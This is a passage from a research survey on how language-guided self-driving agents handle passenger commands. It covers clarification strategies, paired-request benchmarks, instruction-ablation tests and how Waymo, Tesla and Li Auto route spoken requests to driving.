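The agent with a perfect benchmark score was the worst at handling wrong commands, and the safest agent had a mediocre score. Carton and colleagues suggest that the perfect-scoring agent had learned to rely on road markings. When told to take a turn that didn't exist, it started to turn and then had no lines to follow. When told to go straight at a junction with no road ahead, Learning by Cheating usually drove on, even towards a wall. Its training data contained no wrong commands, so it had never learned how to handle one.

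The test used one town from the agents' training, in clear weather and without other traffic. It was also small, with only ten runs for each kind of error at each kind of junction. But the difference between 3 and 35 unsafe runs out of 60 is hard to attribute to chance, and it appeared under commands that the standard benchmark never included.

A safe run could still serve the passenger poorly. At junctions where it couldn't go straight, the safest agent turned left or right arbitrarily. Carton and colleagues count this as success because they were testing safety, but a taxi that did this would be guessing what the passenger wanted without saying so.

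### Act, take a safe default, ask or decline

When an instruction doesn't settle what to do, a car has four main options, and each has its own cost while the car is moving:

| Response | When it fits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest meaning | One manoeuvre fits, or a mistake is cheap | A wrong turn that nobody notices until later |
| Take a safe default, such as staying in lane or pulling over | The meaning is unclear and time is short | A missed turn, or a hazard if the car stops in traffic |
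| Ask | Several manoeuvres fit and there is time for an answer | Seconds, distance and the passenger's patience |
| Decline | No legal or safe manoeuvre fits | A passenger whose reasonable request the car turns down by mistake |

A simple rule covers the choice between acting and asking. Let p be the probability that the likeliest meaning is correct, W the cost of a wrong turn and Q the cost of a question. Asking is better if

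(1 − p) × W > Q

Suppose that a wrong turn adds three minutes to the trip and a question bothers the passenger as much as a seven-second delay. If left and right are equally likely, guessing adds an expected 90 seconds, so the car should ask. If the car is 98% sure, guessing adds an expected 3.6 seconds, so it should act without asking. The car should ask only when the expected delay from guessing is more than seven seconds.

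In a moving car, Q depends on when the passenger speaks. The passenger recorded by Martinez-Sanchez and Greer typically gave the first instruction 22.8 seconds and 176 metres before the end of the manoeuvre, an average speed of about 28 km/h. If a question and its answer take seven seconds, the car travels 54 metres at that speed and still has more than 120 metres left. If the passenger says "turn here" four seconds before the corner, the car passes the corner before the answer comes.

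A car therefore needs a default action even when it asks the user for clarification. In *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), a robot that detects an ambiguous request suspends its motor control, asks the user a question and waits. A robot working at a table can do that safely, but a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second while it waits. Going straight on by default commits the car to a road, and it wasn't possible at 67 of the 321 encounters. Slowing down on the approach leaves more options available, but it also slows the traffic behind.

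Declining has a cost that is easier to measure. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cartender*, trained an agent to pay less attention to instructions that don't suit the scene. For each instruction, it computes a compatibility score g between 0 and 1, which is its confidence about the requested manoeuvre multiplied by the estimated probability that the scene allows it. The path generator then combines its output without the instruction, v₀, and its output with it, v₁:

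v = v₀ + g × (v₁ − v₀)

The instruction has its full effect at g = 1 and none at g = 0. On recorded real scenes, this reduced the share of infeasible instructions the agent carried out from 53.4% to 14.2%. In a separate test, however, the share of feasible requests it fulfilled fell from 61.6% to 43.8%.

Chen and colleagues also average two rates from that test: how often the agent fulfils feasible requests and how often it validly leaves infeasible ones undone. The average rose from 54.1% to 64.8%, but a constant g, which weakens every instruction equally, raised it to 61.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from following all instructions less closely, and only a small part from recognising infeasible ones. When Chen and colleagues used the score to sort instructions, about a quarter of those it marked as infeasible were feasible, and it missed about a quarter of the infeasible ones.

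The score clearly helped on another measure. The agent carried out both of two opposed, feasible requests in the same scene 57.0% of the time with the score, compared with 41.7% without it. But Chen and colleagues point out that their method doesn't produce an explicit refusal. The car responds less, and the passenger can't tell whether it declined the request, misheard it or is waiting for a gap in the traffic.

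### Driving agents that answer back

A few driving systems reply to the passenger. In *Giving Commands to a Self-Driving Car* (Deruyttere, Milewski and Moens, 2021), the car detects when it is uncertain about a command and finds the objects that cause the uncertainty. It can also generate a question that describes those objects. The description matters because a useful question has to name the options. *ClarEval* lists generic questions, such as whether the user can give more details, as a separate type of failure.

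*DriVLMe* trains one model to produce both spoken replies and driving actions, but deciding when to speak is harder than combining the two in one model.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids that decision by always asking. A language model turns each request into one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop), restates it and waits for the passenger to confirm before the car acts. This catches misunderstandings, but it also delays the car's response when a passenger shouts "stop". Confirmation makes more sense for "drive faster", where a mistake could be dangerous and a delay hardly matters.

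When the passenger speaks, the system in *Jev with Foresight* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that the command explicitly asks for something harmful or illegal, and the probability that it has nothing to do with driving. The system refuses the command if the first probability is at least 0.8 and holds it for clarification if it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Otherwise, it ignores the command if the second probability is at least 0.5 and carries it out if not. The text of a refused or held command never reaches the part of the system that drives, so odd wording can't accidentally affect the car.

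Under these rules, the system asks a question when it is unsure whether a command is safe, but not when it is unsure what the command means. "Change lanes" doesn't specify a side, but it is harmless and clearly about driving, so by these thresholds the system would carry it out even when both sides are open. Checking how many manoeuvres fit the command would close this gap, and the system already estimates a probability for each manoeuvre it knows.

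Tests of whether cars ask questions at the right time are also at an early stage. *LoCar* (2026), a benchmark for in-car assistants, checks whether the assistant asks a follow-up question instead of making assumptions when a request is ambiguous, and whether it avoids asking for something the user has already said. Both checks grade the conversation, not the driving. You et al. do grade the driving, but none of their six unsafe or impossible requests calls for a question, and their interface gives the car no way to reply in words.

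A test for cars would need both vague and complete instructions, because counting questions wouldn't show whether an agent asks only when it needs to. *CLEAT* (2026) trained text-based agents to ask for missing details, and its best agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. Other agents with similar rates differed a great deal in how well they recognised which instructions needed a question, because some also asked about complete ones. By the definition above, the same sentence could be vague at one junction and complete at another.

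*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that act on speech, points out that clarifying an instruction is useful only if the answer reaches the plan that depends on it. The survey found limited direct evidence about the whole sequence, from a spoken correction to a new plan and the cancellation of the old one. A program can discard a plan it hasn't carried out, but a car may have already started to act on it. If the car has moved into the left-turn lane when the passenger says "no, right", it has to find a safe way back or miss the turn.

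## Does the agent act on the words or on what it sees?

An agent that ignores its instructions drives the same way however a passenger phrases them, so it would look perfectly robust in a rewording test. Consistent driving across rewordings is therefore a strength only if the agent also drives differently when the meaning changes.

To test whether an agent acts on the words or on what it sees, researchers keep the scene fixed and change the request to another one the car could also carry out. You et al. did this in simulation with Language2Drive, a benchmark from October 2026. A month later, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer published a similar test on recordings from real junctions.

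### Two opposed requests from one starting scene

Each test in Language2Drive starts from a scene in which two different manoeuvres are safe and legal. The agent drives the scene twice, once with each request. Both runs start with the same map, traffic, sensor inputs and random seed, and only the request differs.

A program then checks what the car did. For "Turn left at this intersection", the car has to leave by the left exit. For "Park in space B204", it normally has to be inside that space, with a tolerance of 0.2 metres, point within 15 degrees of the right direction and stay still for three seconds. A run fails if the car meets the criterion for the opposite request, collides, leaves the road or, in CARLA, runs a red light. The car doesn't have to match a recorded path, so a wide left turn still counts.

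The requests fall into four groups, which You and colleagues call scopes:

| Scope | What the words control | Example of an opposed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic action | One local manoeuvre | Turn left / go straight |
| Persistent behavior | Speed, lane or position relative to another vehicle over a stretch of road | Pass the slow truck / stay behind it |
| Scene-grounded navigation | A named road, area or parking space | Park in B204 / park in B205 |
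| Long-horizon program | An order of stops, a condition or a remembered place | B208, then F206 / F206, then B208 |

The CARLA part has 16 pairs of requests in each of four scopes, or 64 pairs in all. Each request comes in three wordings, which makes 192 pairs, or 384 runs per agent. Another 30 pairs use 23 scenes reconstructed from real recordings. These pairs have one wording each and cover only the first two scopes.

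The CARLA instructions are canonical ones that come from templates and average 7.3 words. The benchmark therefore tests whether words affect the driving at all, not whether an agent can handle rambling requests from a passenger.

### Why "always turn left" scores 50 and 0

For one pair of runs, let s₁ be 1 if the agent completes the first request and 0 if it doesn't, and let s₂ be the same for the opposed request. Then

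individual success = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

paired success = s₁ × s₂

Both measures are percentages averaged over all pairs. If every request to turn left is paired with one to go straight, an agent that always turns left scores 50% on individual success and 0% on paired success.

The individual success rate exceeds the paired success rate by half the share of pairs in which exactly one request succeeded. An agent that succeeds on more than 50% of individual requests must have completed both requests in at least one pair, but at 50% or below it may have no such pairs.

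An agent that ignores the instruction can't have any paired success if all random choices are the same in both runs. It starts both runs with the same effective input, so it takes the same first action, the simulator produces the same next scene, and so on to the end. The two drives are identical, and because each request's success criterion rules out the other's, at most one drive succeeds. Paired success is therefore zero, and individual success is at most 50%.

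This assumes that both runs share the same randomness. Suppose an agent ignores the words and picks a direction at random in each run, turning left with probability p and otherwise going straight. It then completes both the request to turn left and the request to go straight with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%, when p is one half. You et al. point out that setting the same seed doesn't guarantee the same random choices, and CARLA runs with the same seed can diverge. A few successful pairs are therefore weak evidence that an agent uses language, but a success rate well above 25% would be strong evidence.

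### 118 successes and four pairs

None of the six main agents came close to that rate in CARLA:

| Agent | Requests completed, of 384 | Individual success | Pairs completed, of 192 | Paired success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 12.24% | 0 | 0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 8.07% | 2 | 1.04% |
| SimLingo | 30 | 7.81% | 2 | 1.04% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 7 | 1.82% | 0 | 0% |
| OneVL | 2 | 0.52% | 0 | 0% |
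| Impromptu-VLA | 1 | 0.26% | 0 | 0% |

The agents completed 118 requests in 2,304 runs. The four successful pairs account for eight of these, which leaves 110 successes without a successful counterpart. The benchmark's headline figure of 93.2% is 110 / 118.

The figure may not mean that the agents ignored the words, because agents that understood every sentence but drove too badly to finish most tasks could produce nearly the same result. LMDrive completed about 12% of its requests. If success on one request were independent of success on its opposite, and all tasks were equally hard, only about 12% of LMDrive's successes would have a successful counterpart. The same calculation for all six agents predicts about 11 such successes out of 118, so 91% would be unpaired.

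The strict criteria make this a real concern. Under looser ones, SimLingo's individual success rises from 7.81% to 48.70% and its paired success from 1.04% to 35.94%. The higher figures don't prove that SimLingo followed the words either, because the looser criteria don't always require the car to avoid the opposite outcome, so one drive may meet the criteria for both outcomes.

It's also unclear how thoroughly the CARLA tasks were checked. You et al. state that a driving program with access to the hidden targets completed both requests of every pair under three seeds. They document all 180 of these runs for the reconstructed scenes, but for CARLA their detailed account describes 47 targeted live checks and checks of the map geometry. Some CARLA tasks may therefore be harder to complete than intended.

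Steadiness across wordings isn't enough. A test of rewording alone would have favoured LMDrive, which never completed both a request and its opposite in the same wording. LMDrive completed 17 requests in at least one wording, and 14 of those in all three. SimLingo and Alpamayo 1.5 did complete pairs of opposite requests, but they were much less steady. The outcome changed with the wording for 9 of the 15 requests that SimLingo ever completed, and for 12 of Alpamayo 1.5's 16.

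No agent completed a pair under all three wordings, but this doesn't always mean that a new wording confused the agent. At one junction, SimLingo met the looser criterion for a left turn with all three wordings but failed the strict one twice because of a safety violation. When asked to go straight there, it succeeded every time. You et al. used only one seed, so they can't tell how many of these changes came from the wording rather than ordinary variation between runs.

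The text an agent writes about its driving doesn't settle the question either. When told "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck", Alpamayo 1.5 overtook the truck and described doing so. In another run, it correctly stayed in its lane but described a lane change.

### Good driving with almost no response to the request

The reconstructed scenes offer better evidence that some agents barely respond to words, because many agents drove well there. Alpamayo 1.5 drove almost perfectly but carried out only 7 of the 60 requests, and never both requests in a pair. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super carried out 8 requests and also completed no pairs. Across eight agents and 240 pairs, SimLingo completed the only pair, driving at 3–7 km/h and then at 8–12 km/h as asked.

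The paths are more informative than these counts. For each pair, You et al. measured how far apart the car was in the two runs at matching times after the instruction. The median distance was 0.15 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.23 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super. In the pairs that asked for different speeds, Alpamayo 1.5's speed typically differed by 0.21 km/h. Some of these pairs asked for speeds that were close together, but even for one that asked for about 20 and about 22 km/h, 0.21 km/h is only about a tenth of the requested difference.

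A larger response isn't necessarily correct. Impromptu-VLA's paths were typically 3.07 metres apart, compared with 2.61 for SimLingo, but Impromptu-VLA completed none of the requests.

The progress score can't detect any of this. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 when asked to keep its lane and also when asked to move one lane left, which it failed to do. The score accepts any position within five metres of the reference path, more than the width of a normal lane.

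An open-loop test on Waymo recordings comes closest to the pattern of always turning left. It used 241 pairs of opposed requests, either to drive at different speeds or to stop and to keep going. DriveMA-2B's predictions satisfied 38.4% of the individual requests but both requests in only 1.2% of pairs. If the two outcomes were unrelated and all the tasks equally hard, the second figure would be about 15%. Fast-dDrive and two versions of Qwen-Drive satisfied about 35% of individual requests but both requests in none of the pairs, compared with about 12% expected under the same assumptions. Poor driving can't easily explain why the models satisfied many individual requests but almost never both in a pair.

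In a larger set of 441 pairs from the same recordings, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average, while the models' two predictions were 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart. The car never drove the predicted paths, so steering or braking errors did not affect these distances.

### Six unsafe requests

An agent that ignores words can also seem safe. In six extra cases, You and colleagues asked for dangerous, illegal or impossible actions: parking in an occupied space (twice), unsafe overtaking, driving less than a second behind another car, breaking a speed limit, and an unsafe cut-in. LMDrive stayed safe in five of the six cases, Alpamayo 1.5 and Qwen-Drive in one each, and the other three main agents in none. Alpamayo 1.5 performed the forbidden action twice.

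LMDrive's result may reflect good judgement, or LMDrive may have driven on as it would have done anyway. Harmless versions of the same requests would help separate these explanations, but the test didn't include any. The agents had more trouble when the right response was a safe substitute, such as using another space when the requested one was occupied, and none of the 24 attempts at such tasks succeeded. Six cases are too few to rank the agents.

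### Removing the passenger's words

You et al. acknowledge that a paired failure doesn't show why the agent failed, since it may distinguish two requests and still fail to carry one out. They suggest removing the instruction as a further check. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer did this with four models, using the drives on which their passenger gave directions. At 5,012 moments when an instruction was active, each model predicted the next three seconds of driving once with the passenger's words and once without them.

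They tested each model as released and again after fine-tuning (further training) on 54 drives guided by Google Maps. The table shows how much the passenger's words changed the average displacement error (ADE), in metres. A negative number means that the words helped:

| Model | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | −0.010 | +0.007 |
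| Qwen-Drive | −0.046 | −0.052 |
| Impromptu VLA | +0.008 | −0.025 |

Only Qwen-Drive clearly benefited from the words as released, and its error fell by just about 6%. Impromptu VLA was never trained to follow instructions, so it served as a control.

Fine-tuning helped much more than the instructions did. It cut the four models' errors by 23% to 59%, but most of this improvement remained when the instruction was removed. Alpamayo 1.5's error fell from 1.887 to 0.775 metres with the instruction and from 1.863 to 0.772 without it. It also went from predicting 30% of left turns and 6% of right turns to predicting 83% of each. It had apparently adapted to the camera, the roads or the style of driving. The passenger also spoke quite differently from the app, so a model that had learned to use the app's prompts might still have gained little from the passenger's instructions.

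The ADE test requires little language. A simple formula that uses neither images nor words, and assumes the car keeps its current speed and rate of turn, had an error of 1.331 metres. This was lower than the error of either Alpamayo model as released. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Alpamayo 2 Super, which received one real camera image and six black ones in place of its usual views.

However, a small change in ADE doesn't prove that a model ignores instructions. At many of the tested moments, the manoeuvre was still too far away to affect the next three seconds of driving. Once the car had begun to turn, its motion revealed the manoeuvre. As released, Alpamayo 2 Super correctly predicted about 90% of turns, although the passenger's words made almost no difference to its average error.

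### Asking for a different turn at a real junction

In the junction test, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer instructed models to make manoeuvres that the recorded driver didn't make. They stopped each of their 321 recorded junction encounters 15 metres before the stop line, 5 metres before it and at the line. With the images and the car's past motion fixed, they asked each model for every legal manoeuvre, and also ran it without an instruction. They counted a predicted path as a turn if its final heading was more than 30 degrees to one side.

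Some predictions match a request by accident. The gain corrects for this:

gain = accuracy with the instruction − accuracy without it

Both accuracies refer to the same requested manoeuvres. The table covers only legal manoeuvres that the recorded driver didn't take, with the gain in percentage points in brackets:

| Model and input | 15 m before the line | 5 m before the line |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31% (+2) | 27% (+2) |
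| Alpamayo 1.5, fine-tuned | 24% (+4) | 13% (+3) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% (+8) | 10% (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned | 55% (+31) | 25% (+18) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43% (+19) | 34% (+21) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only, fine-tuned | 42% (+17) | 35% (+22) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and discrete command | 78% (+54) | 89% (+77) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29% (0) | 27% (0) |
| Impromptu VLA, fine-tuned | 29% (0) | 14% (−1) |

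At 15 metres, Impromptu VLA's predictions matched 29% of the requests whether or not the model received them, which shows why the gain matters. Alpamayo 1.5's 31% is hardly better evidence of following instructions.

Given only a sentence, Qwen-Drive planned the requested alternative 43% of the time at 15 metres and 34% at 5 metres. Adding a discrete command, such as LEFT, raised these figures to 78% and 89%. The scene and the requested manoeuvre were the same, so the planner could often produce the right path but failed to do so from the sentence alone. Fine-tuning on spoken app directions barely changed the sentence-only results, though it reduced the model's ADE.

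Alpamayo 2 Super shows the opposite mismatch. After fine-tuning, its gain at 15 metres rose from 8 to 31 points, but the passenger's words still had almost no effect on its ADE. Anyone looking only at ADE would have concluded that the model hadn't learned to respond to instructions.

At the stop line, fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super planned only 4% of the alternatives, while Qwen-Drive with the discrete command planned 93%. The published results list the same figures there for Qwen-Drive with only a sentence, but the discussion attributes the 93% to the version with the command, so the figure isn't reliable evidence that the sentence alone worked.

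The recorded history makes these late tests hard to interpret. If the driver was about to go straight, the model's images and motion data come from a car with the speed and position for going straight. When the model then gets the instruction to turn left, the car may be going too fast to turn, so continuing straight could be a sensible prediction rather than a failure to understand. A car that had received the instruction earlier would have slowed down, but the recorded data can't reflect that.

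To test the effect of this history, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer made the car appear parked at the line by repeating the current image and setting its past motion to zero. Fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super's gain rose from 3 to 15 points, and the difference in heading between its left and right plans grew from 7 to 40 degrees. The words had more influence when the history no longer pointed to another manoeuvre. But the gain for Qwen-Drive with the command fell from 86 points to 15. The experiment can't show whether past images or past motion matter more because it changed both together, and a frozen video is also unlike normal input. A closed-loop test would be needed to see whether any of these plans lead to a completed turn.

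### Why a planner can ignore even a clear command

Many planners ignore discrete commands too, although Qwen-Drive's results might suggest that such commands solve the problem. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed the command in recorded NAVSIM scenes and tested 23 driving models. In the 334 cases where the car could reach the newly requested route within two seconds, the best model succeeded 22.46% of the time, and the average was 10.01%. To succeed, a model had to produce valid plans for both the old and the new command, as well as a safe path within the permitted road area.

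Models with high driving scores often did worse. Every model that scored above 85 on NAVSIM's usual measure in these scenes succeeded in at most 1.80% of the cases. The late change of command probably accounts for some failures, since the average success rate fell from 15.6% in the least urgent cases to 3.2% in the most urgent. But in other cases in the benchmark, a model can succeed by ignoring the command, because the right response is to wait or to reject an impossible turn. DynVLA Stage 2 averaged 64.5% on those cases but never succeeded when it had to take the new route.

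*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced this problem inside one planner, WA-JEPA. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right moved the end of the planned path by less than one degree, no more than changing the model's random noise did. The command did reach the network, and its effect at the input was about as large as that of a 1 m/s change in speed. But the speed change turned the final plan by 2.5 degrees, so the network was using the speed and not the command.

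When researchers set the command to "straight" in 300 test scenes in which the driver turned, WA-JEPA still planned the turn in 279 of them. It could learn to plan turns without relying on the command because the car's past motion already showed the turn in 78% of the turns it trained on. Such a planner can do well without a command where the road allows only one way forward. In closed-loop tests, WA-JEPA reached the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one way forward, but at only 65% of those with a choice.

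Robots that handle objects can learn the same shortcut. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone completed 44.6% of its tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image usually revealed the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that robot arms given a new instruction in a familiar scene still tended to reach for the object from the task they had been trained on.

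An instruction may also affect the agent too weakly to change what it does. *NavBind* (2026) tests for this in navigation robots at 3,252 points where two routes are possible. It measures whether an instruction makes the matching actions more likely, even if the robot chooses the same actions as before. Neither paired success nor the junction test would detect such a change.

Some planners respond to their commands. Gao and colleagues found that swapping the left and right commands at T-junctions turned the plans of UniAD and AutoVLA by about 80 degrees. A third model, DrivoR, responded that strongly only once it had slowed down, which fits the idea that a car's motion can affect its plan more than the command does.

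It is harder to tell whether Alpamayo 1.5 acts on the words or on what it sees. In LaWanle's tests, when its written reasoning gave the wrong turn direction, its plan mostly followed the navigation text, so the text had some influence. But at the real junctions, an instruction improved its accuracy by only about two points. The model had four cameras and directions for the recorded route in the LaWanle drives, but one camera and instructions for other routes in the junction test. Nobody has yet varied the cameras and the routes separately.

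## When does a benchmark score overstate reliability in real use?

A benchmark score overstates an agent's reliability if the agent does worse on people's actual commands than on the canonical instructions in the test. The size of the gap depends on how often people use each kind of wording, which nobody has measured. The gap matters only in cars whose driving responds to the passenger's words, and as of late 2026 Waymo's and Tesla's cars mostly don't work that way.

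### Reliability as a weighted average

Suppose that user commands fall into a few kinds, such as canonical, paraphrased, ambiguous and noisy. Let wₖ be the share of commands that belong to kind k, and pₖ the agent's performance on that kind. The shares add up to 1, and reliability in use is

U = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A benchmark with only canonical instructions gives them a weight of 1 and every other kind a weight of 0. Its score, B, is therefore the agent's performance on canonical instructions alone. The benchmark overstates reliability by

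B − U = w₁(B − p₁) + w₂(B − p₂) + … + wₙ(B − pₙ)

The overall loss in performance is the sum of the losses on each kind of command, weighted by how often users give that kind. A rare wording that makes the agent drive very badly may therefore matter less than a common phrasing that lowers its score by a few points.

Performance on each kind of wording should be measured in the situations where people use it. ICR-Drive, the rewording test by Hamid and colleagues, makes instructions vague anywhere on the route, including at junctions where the car could turn either way. The test overstates the harm from vague wording if passengers say "turn here" mostly where there is only one turn, and understates it if they get vaguer at complicated junctions because they are lost or in a hurry.

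### A worked example with an invented mix

Suppose that 40% of commands are canonical, 30% paraphrased, 20% ambiguous and 10% noisy. These shares are invented. They leave out misleading text, since passengers don't normally order a car off their own route. With the driving scores from ICR-Drive's template rewrites, LMDrive's reliability on short routes is

0.4 × 70.40 + 0.3 × 55.46 + 0.2 × 55.22 + 0.1 × 56.03 = 61.4

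The table repeats the calculation for both agents and both sources of rewrites:

| Agent and routes | Canonical only | Mix, template rewrites | Mix, GPT-4o rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, short | 70.4 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| BEVDriver, short | 70.2 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| LMDrive, long | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| BEVDriver, long | 48.9 | 43.1 | 43.4 |

On short routes, the benchmark overstates LMDrive's score by 9 or 13.5 points, depending on who rewrote the instructions. On long routes, it understates the score by about one point, which is well within the variation between runs. BEVDriver loses about 5 points in all four comparisons, but its baseline may come from another laboratory's runs. Readers therefore can't correct published scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

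The mix of commands matters more in some rows than in others. With the template rewrites, LMDrive scores 55 or 56 on short routes for all three non-canonical kinds, so its overall score depends almost entirely on the share of canonical commands. If nobody used canonical wording, the score would be 55.5. On long routes, the mix can determine whether LMDrive scores above or below the benchmark's 35.6. Raising the share of ambiguous commands from 20% to 40%, and reducing the canonical share by the same amount, lowers its score from 36.7 to 35.3.

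A canonical share of 40% may be too high. The passenger whom Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded never gave a distance, and named a road for only one manoeuvre in 87. The share could be even lower in a car with a navigation system, because people would have little reason to dictate turns on a planned route. They would speak up when they wanted something the map doesn't offer, such as a particular driveway, and those requests are often the hardest to phrase clearly.

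### How small failure rates add up over a ride

Because ICR-Drive rewrote all of a route's instructions in one style, 40% of passengers in the example always use the canonical wording, 30% always paraphrase, and so on. Real passengers mix styles within a ride, and modeling that requires the success rate for each instruction.

If an agent succeeds on 95% of instructions and its mistakes are independent, it gets ten right in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The passenger in the recordings spoke about once every 28 seconds, so ten instructions would take less than five minutes.

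The gap between the benchmark and real use also widens over several instructions. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of canonical instructions and 90% of all others. With the same invented mix of 40% canonical instructions and 60% others, its average success rate is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 93.6%, about five points below the benchmark figure. A ride with ten instructions would be faultless 90% of the time at the benchmark rate (0.99¹⁰), but only 52% of the time at the average rate (0.936¹⁰).

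The true figure could be less bleak for two reasons. First, mistakes probably cluster, because an agent that misunderstands one person's accent or phrasing will fail that person repeatedly while serving others well. For the same average success rate, clustering produces more rides without mistakes, but it also means the feature hardly works for some passengers. Second, many rides need only one or two spoken commands because the car already has the destination. After a wrong turn, such a car can plan a new route, whereas CARLA ends the run once the agent is too far from the original route.

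### Do a passenger's words reach the planner?

ICR-Drive's results apply to a car on the road only if the passenger's words reach the planner, the planner responds to them, and no later component catches the planner's mistakes. Cars now in service differ on all three conditions.

Waymo keeps its voice assistant almost entirely separate from the driving. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced Google's Gemini to its new Ojai robotaxis in July and described it as independent of the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car. Waymo confirms that a request to pull over is the only thing a rider can tell Gemini that affects the car's movement or route. The assistant stays inactive until the rider presses a button, so the car doesn't have to pick commands out of a conversation. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) announced in August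 that the assistant was live.

Such a separation appears in an earlier, unreleased version of the assistant's prompt, which let Gemini control temperature, lighting and music but not the route (Dataconomy, 2025). According to Wong, who published an account of the prompt, the assistant first had to check whether a request matched one of a fixed set of control types. The released version may differ. With a design like this, odd phrasing could make the assistant pick the wrong function or none, but it couldn't change the car's path through a junction.

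A pullover is the one exception, and the wording can matter there too. "Pull over after the bus stop" includes a location as well as a request to stop. Waymo doesn't explain whether the driving system receives the location. If it receives only the request, the car may stop somewhere safe that isn't where the rider meant.

Tesla drivers can change the route by voice, but they cannot yet control individual manoeuvres that way. They can use Grok, an AI chatbot, to add stops and change the route during a drive, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). The car's driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), then follows the new route. A misheard street name can therefore already send the car to the wrong place, although the planner never receives the sentence. Drivers can sometimes get FSD to take a different exit at a junction by switching on the indicator early, which is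 in effect a discrete command.

In June 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla would add spoken control of FSD through Grok in "about 3 months or so". ArenaEV's *This is when Tesla's FSD gets voice controls through Grok* warned that his launch dates often slip. In July, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told an owner who asked for such a feature that the company was "working on it". Electrek listed calls, media, climate, the glovebox and navigation among the functions Grok could control after Tesla's summer update. Spoken driving commands don't seem to have launched by early December.

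The commands users have asked for look little like benchmark instructions. The owner who wrote to Elluswamy wanted to tell the car which driveway to use by saying, in effect, "that's the house". The user Musk replied to suggested "Hey Grok, turn right here" and "Drop at entrance first, then park far away". These requests depend on pointing, on timing, or on remembering a second step while carrying out the first. If owners use the finished feature as these two imagine, canonical instructions will be a small share of the commands it receives.

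Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has gone furthest of these companies in letting speech affect the driving. In May 2025 it promised that its new driving model would carry out spoken driving instructions, according to 环球网's *理想L系列智能焕新版发布* (2025). That September, it began a full rollout of the model to cars with its more advanced driver-assistance system. ChinaEVHome's *Li Auto VLA Remote Summon Reported?* (2025) reports that the company held back one function, remote summoning, so the spoken instructions presumably shipped. A January 2026 update added parking at fast-charging stations on spoken request, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Launches* (2026).

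The model seems to take in speech and images together, and in that design the wording of a command can affect the path. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* describes it as understanding natural language rather than a set of specific commands, but the examples are "drive slower" and "change to the right lane". Both are canonical commands that contain a clear action and need no landmark, and a wrong response to either is easy to notice. Gasgoo gives a more open-ended example, "Find me a supermarket", from Li Auto's announcement of the technology in March 2025. To apply the weighted average to these cars, we would need to know how often owners give each kind of command and how often the car gets it right, which Li Auto is better placed to find out than any university laboratory.

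In June 2026, Li Auto said its driving model would match Tesla's FSD V14 by the fourth quarter, according to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026). But Tesla's system didn't take spoken driving commands at the time, so Li Auto's model could meet that target without getting better at following instructions.

The label "vision-language-action" (VLA) is not good evidence that a car follows passengers' instructions. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the second version of XPeng's VLA goes directly from vision to action, without first translating visual input into language. XPeng could still accept spoken commands by another route, but a buyer can't infer from the name how those commands would affect the driving.

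It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the planners in these cars respond properly to the words they do receive. The tests with opposed requests used research models, not the software in a Waymo, a Tesla or a Li Auto. If a planner ignored its instructions, the weighted average would equal the benchmark score, but the score would still overstate how well the car follows them.

### Who would notice a mistake?

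In a car with driver assistance, the driver can catch some mistakes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that the system requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. The driver is often the person who gave the command, which helps because a wrong turn can be legal and safe, and only someone who knows what the speaker meant can tell that it's wrong.

Catching mistakes changes the arithmetic. If cₖ is the share of mistakes on kind k that someone corrects in time, reliability becomes

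U = sum of wₖ × (pₖ + (1 − pₖ) × cₖ)

In the example with success rates of 99% and 90%, suppose the driver catches 80% of all mistakes. The share of ten-instruction rides without an uncorrected mistake then rises from 52% to 88%, but the 88% doesn't reflect the driver's effort in stepping in about once every two rides. Field experiments with Talk2Drive, an earlier system for spoken commands that Hamid and colleagues describe, measured the rate of driver takeovers, which captures this effort directly.

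Passengers in a robotaxi can't take the wheel. If the car misunderstands "left at the lights", they can only correct it by speaking again, and if the agent can't handle the way they phrase things, the correction may fail for the same reason. Private cars could end up in a similar position. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla has promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in 2027. If Tesla introduces spoken driving commands around the same time, it will add a new source of mistakes just as drivers stop supervising and correcting the car.

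Software later in the driving system can catch a different set of mistakes. A collision-avoidance system may stop a car from turning into a pedestrian, whatever the instruction was, but it would not normally block a safe turn into the wrong street.

### Wrong turns and collisions

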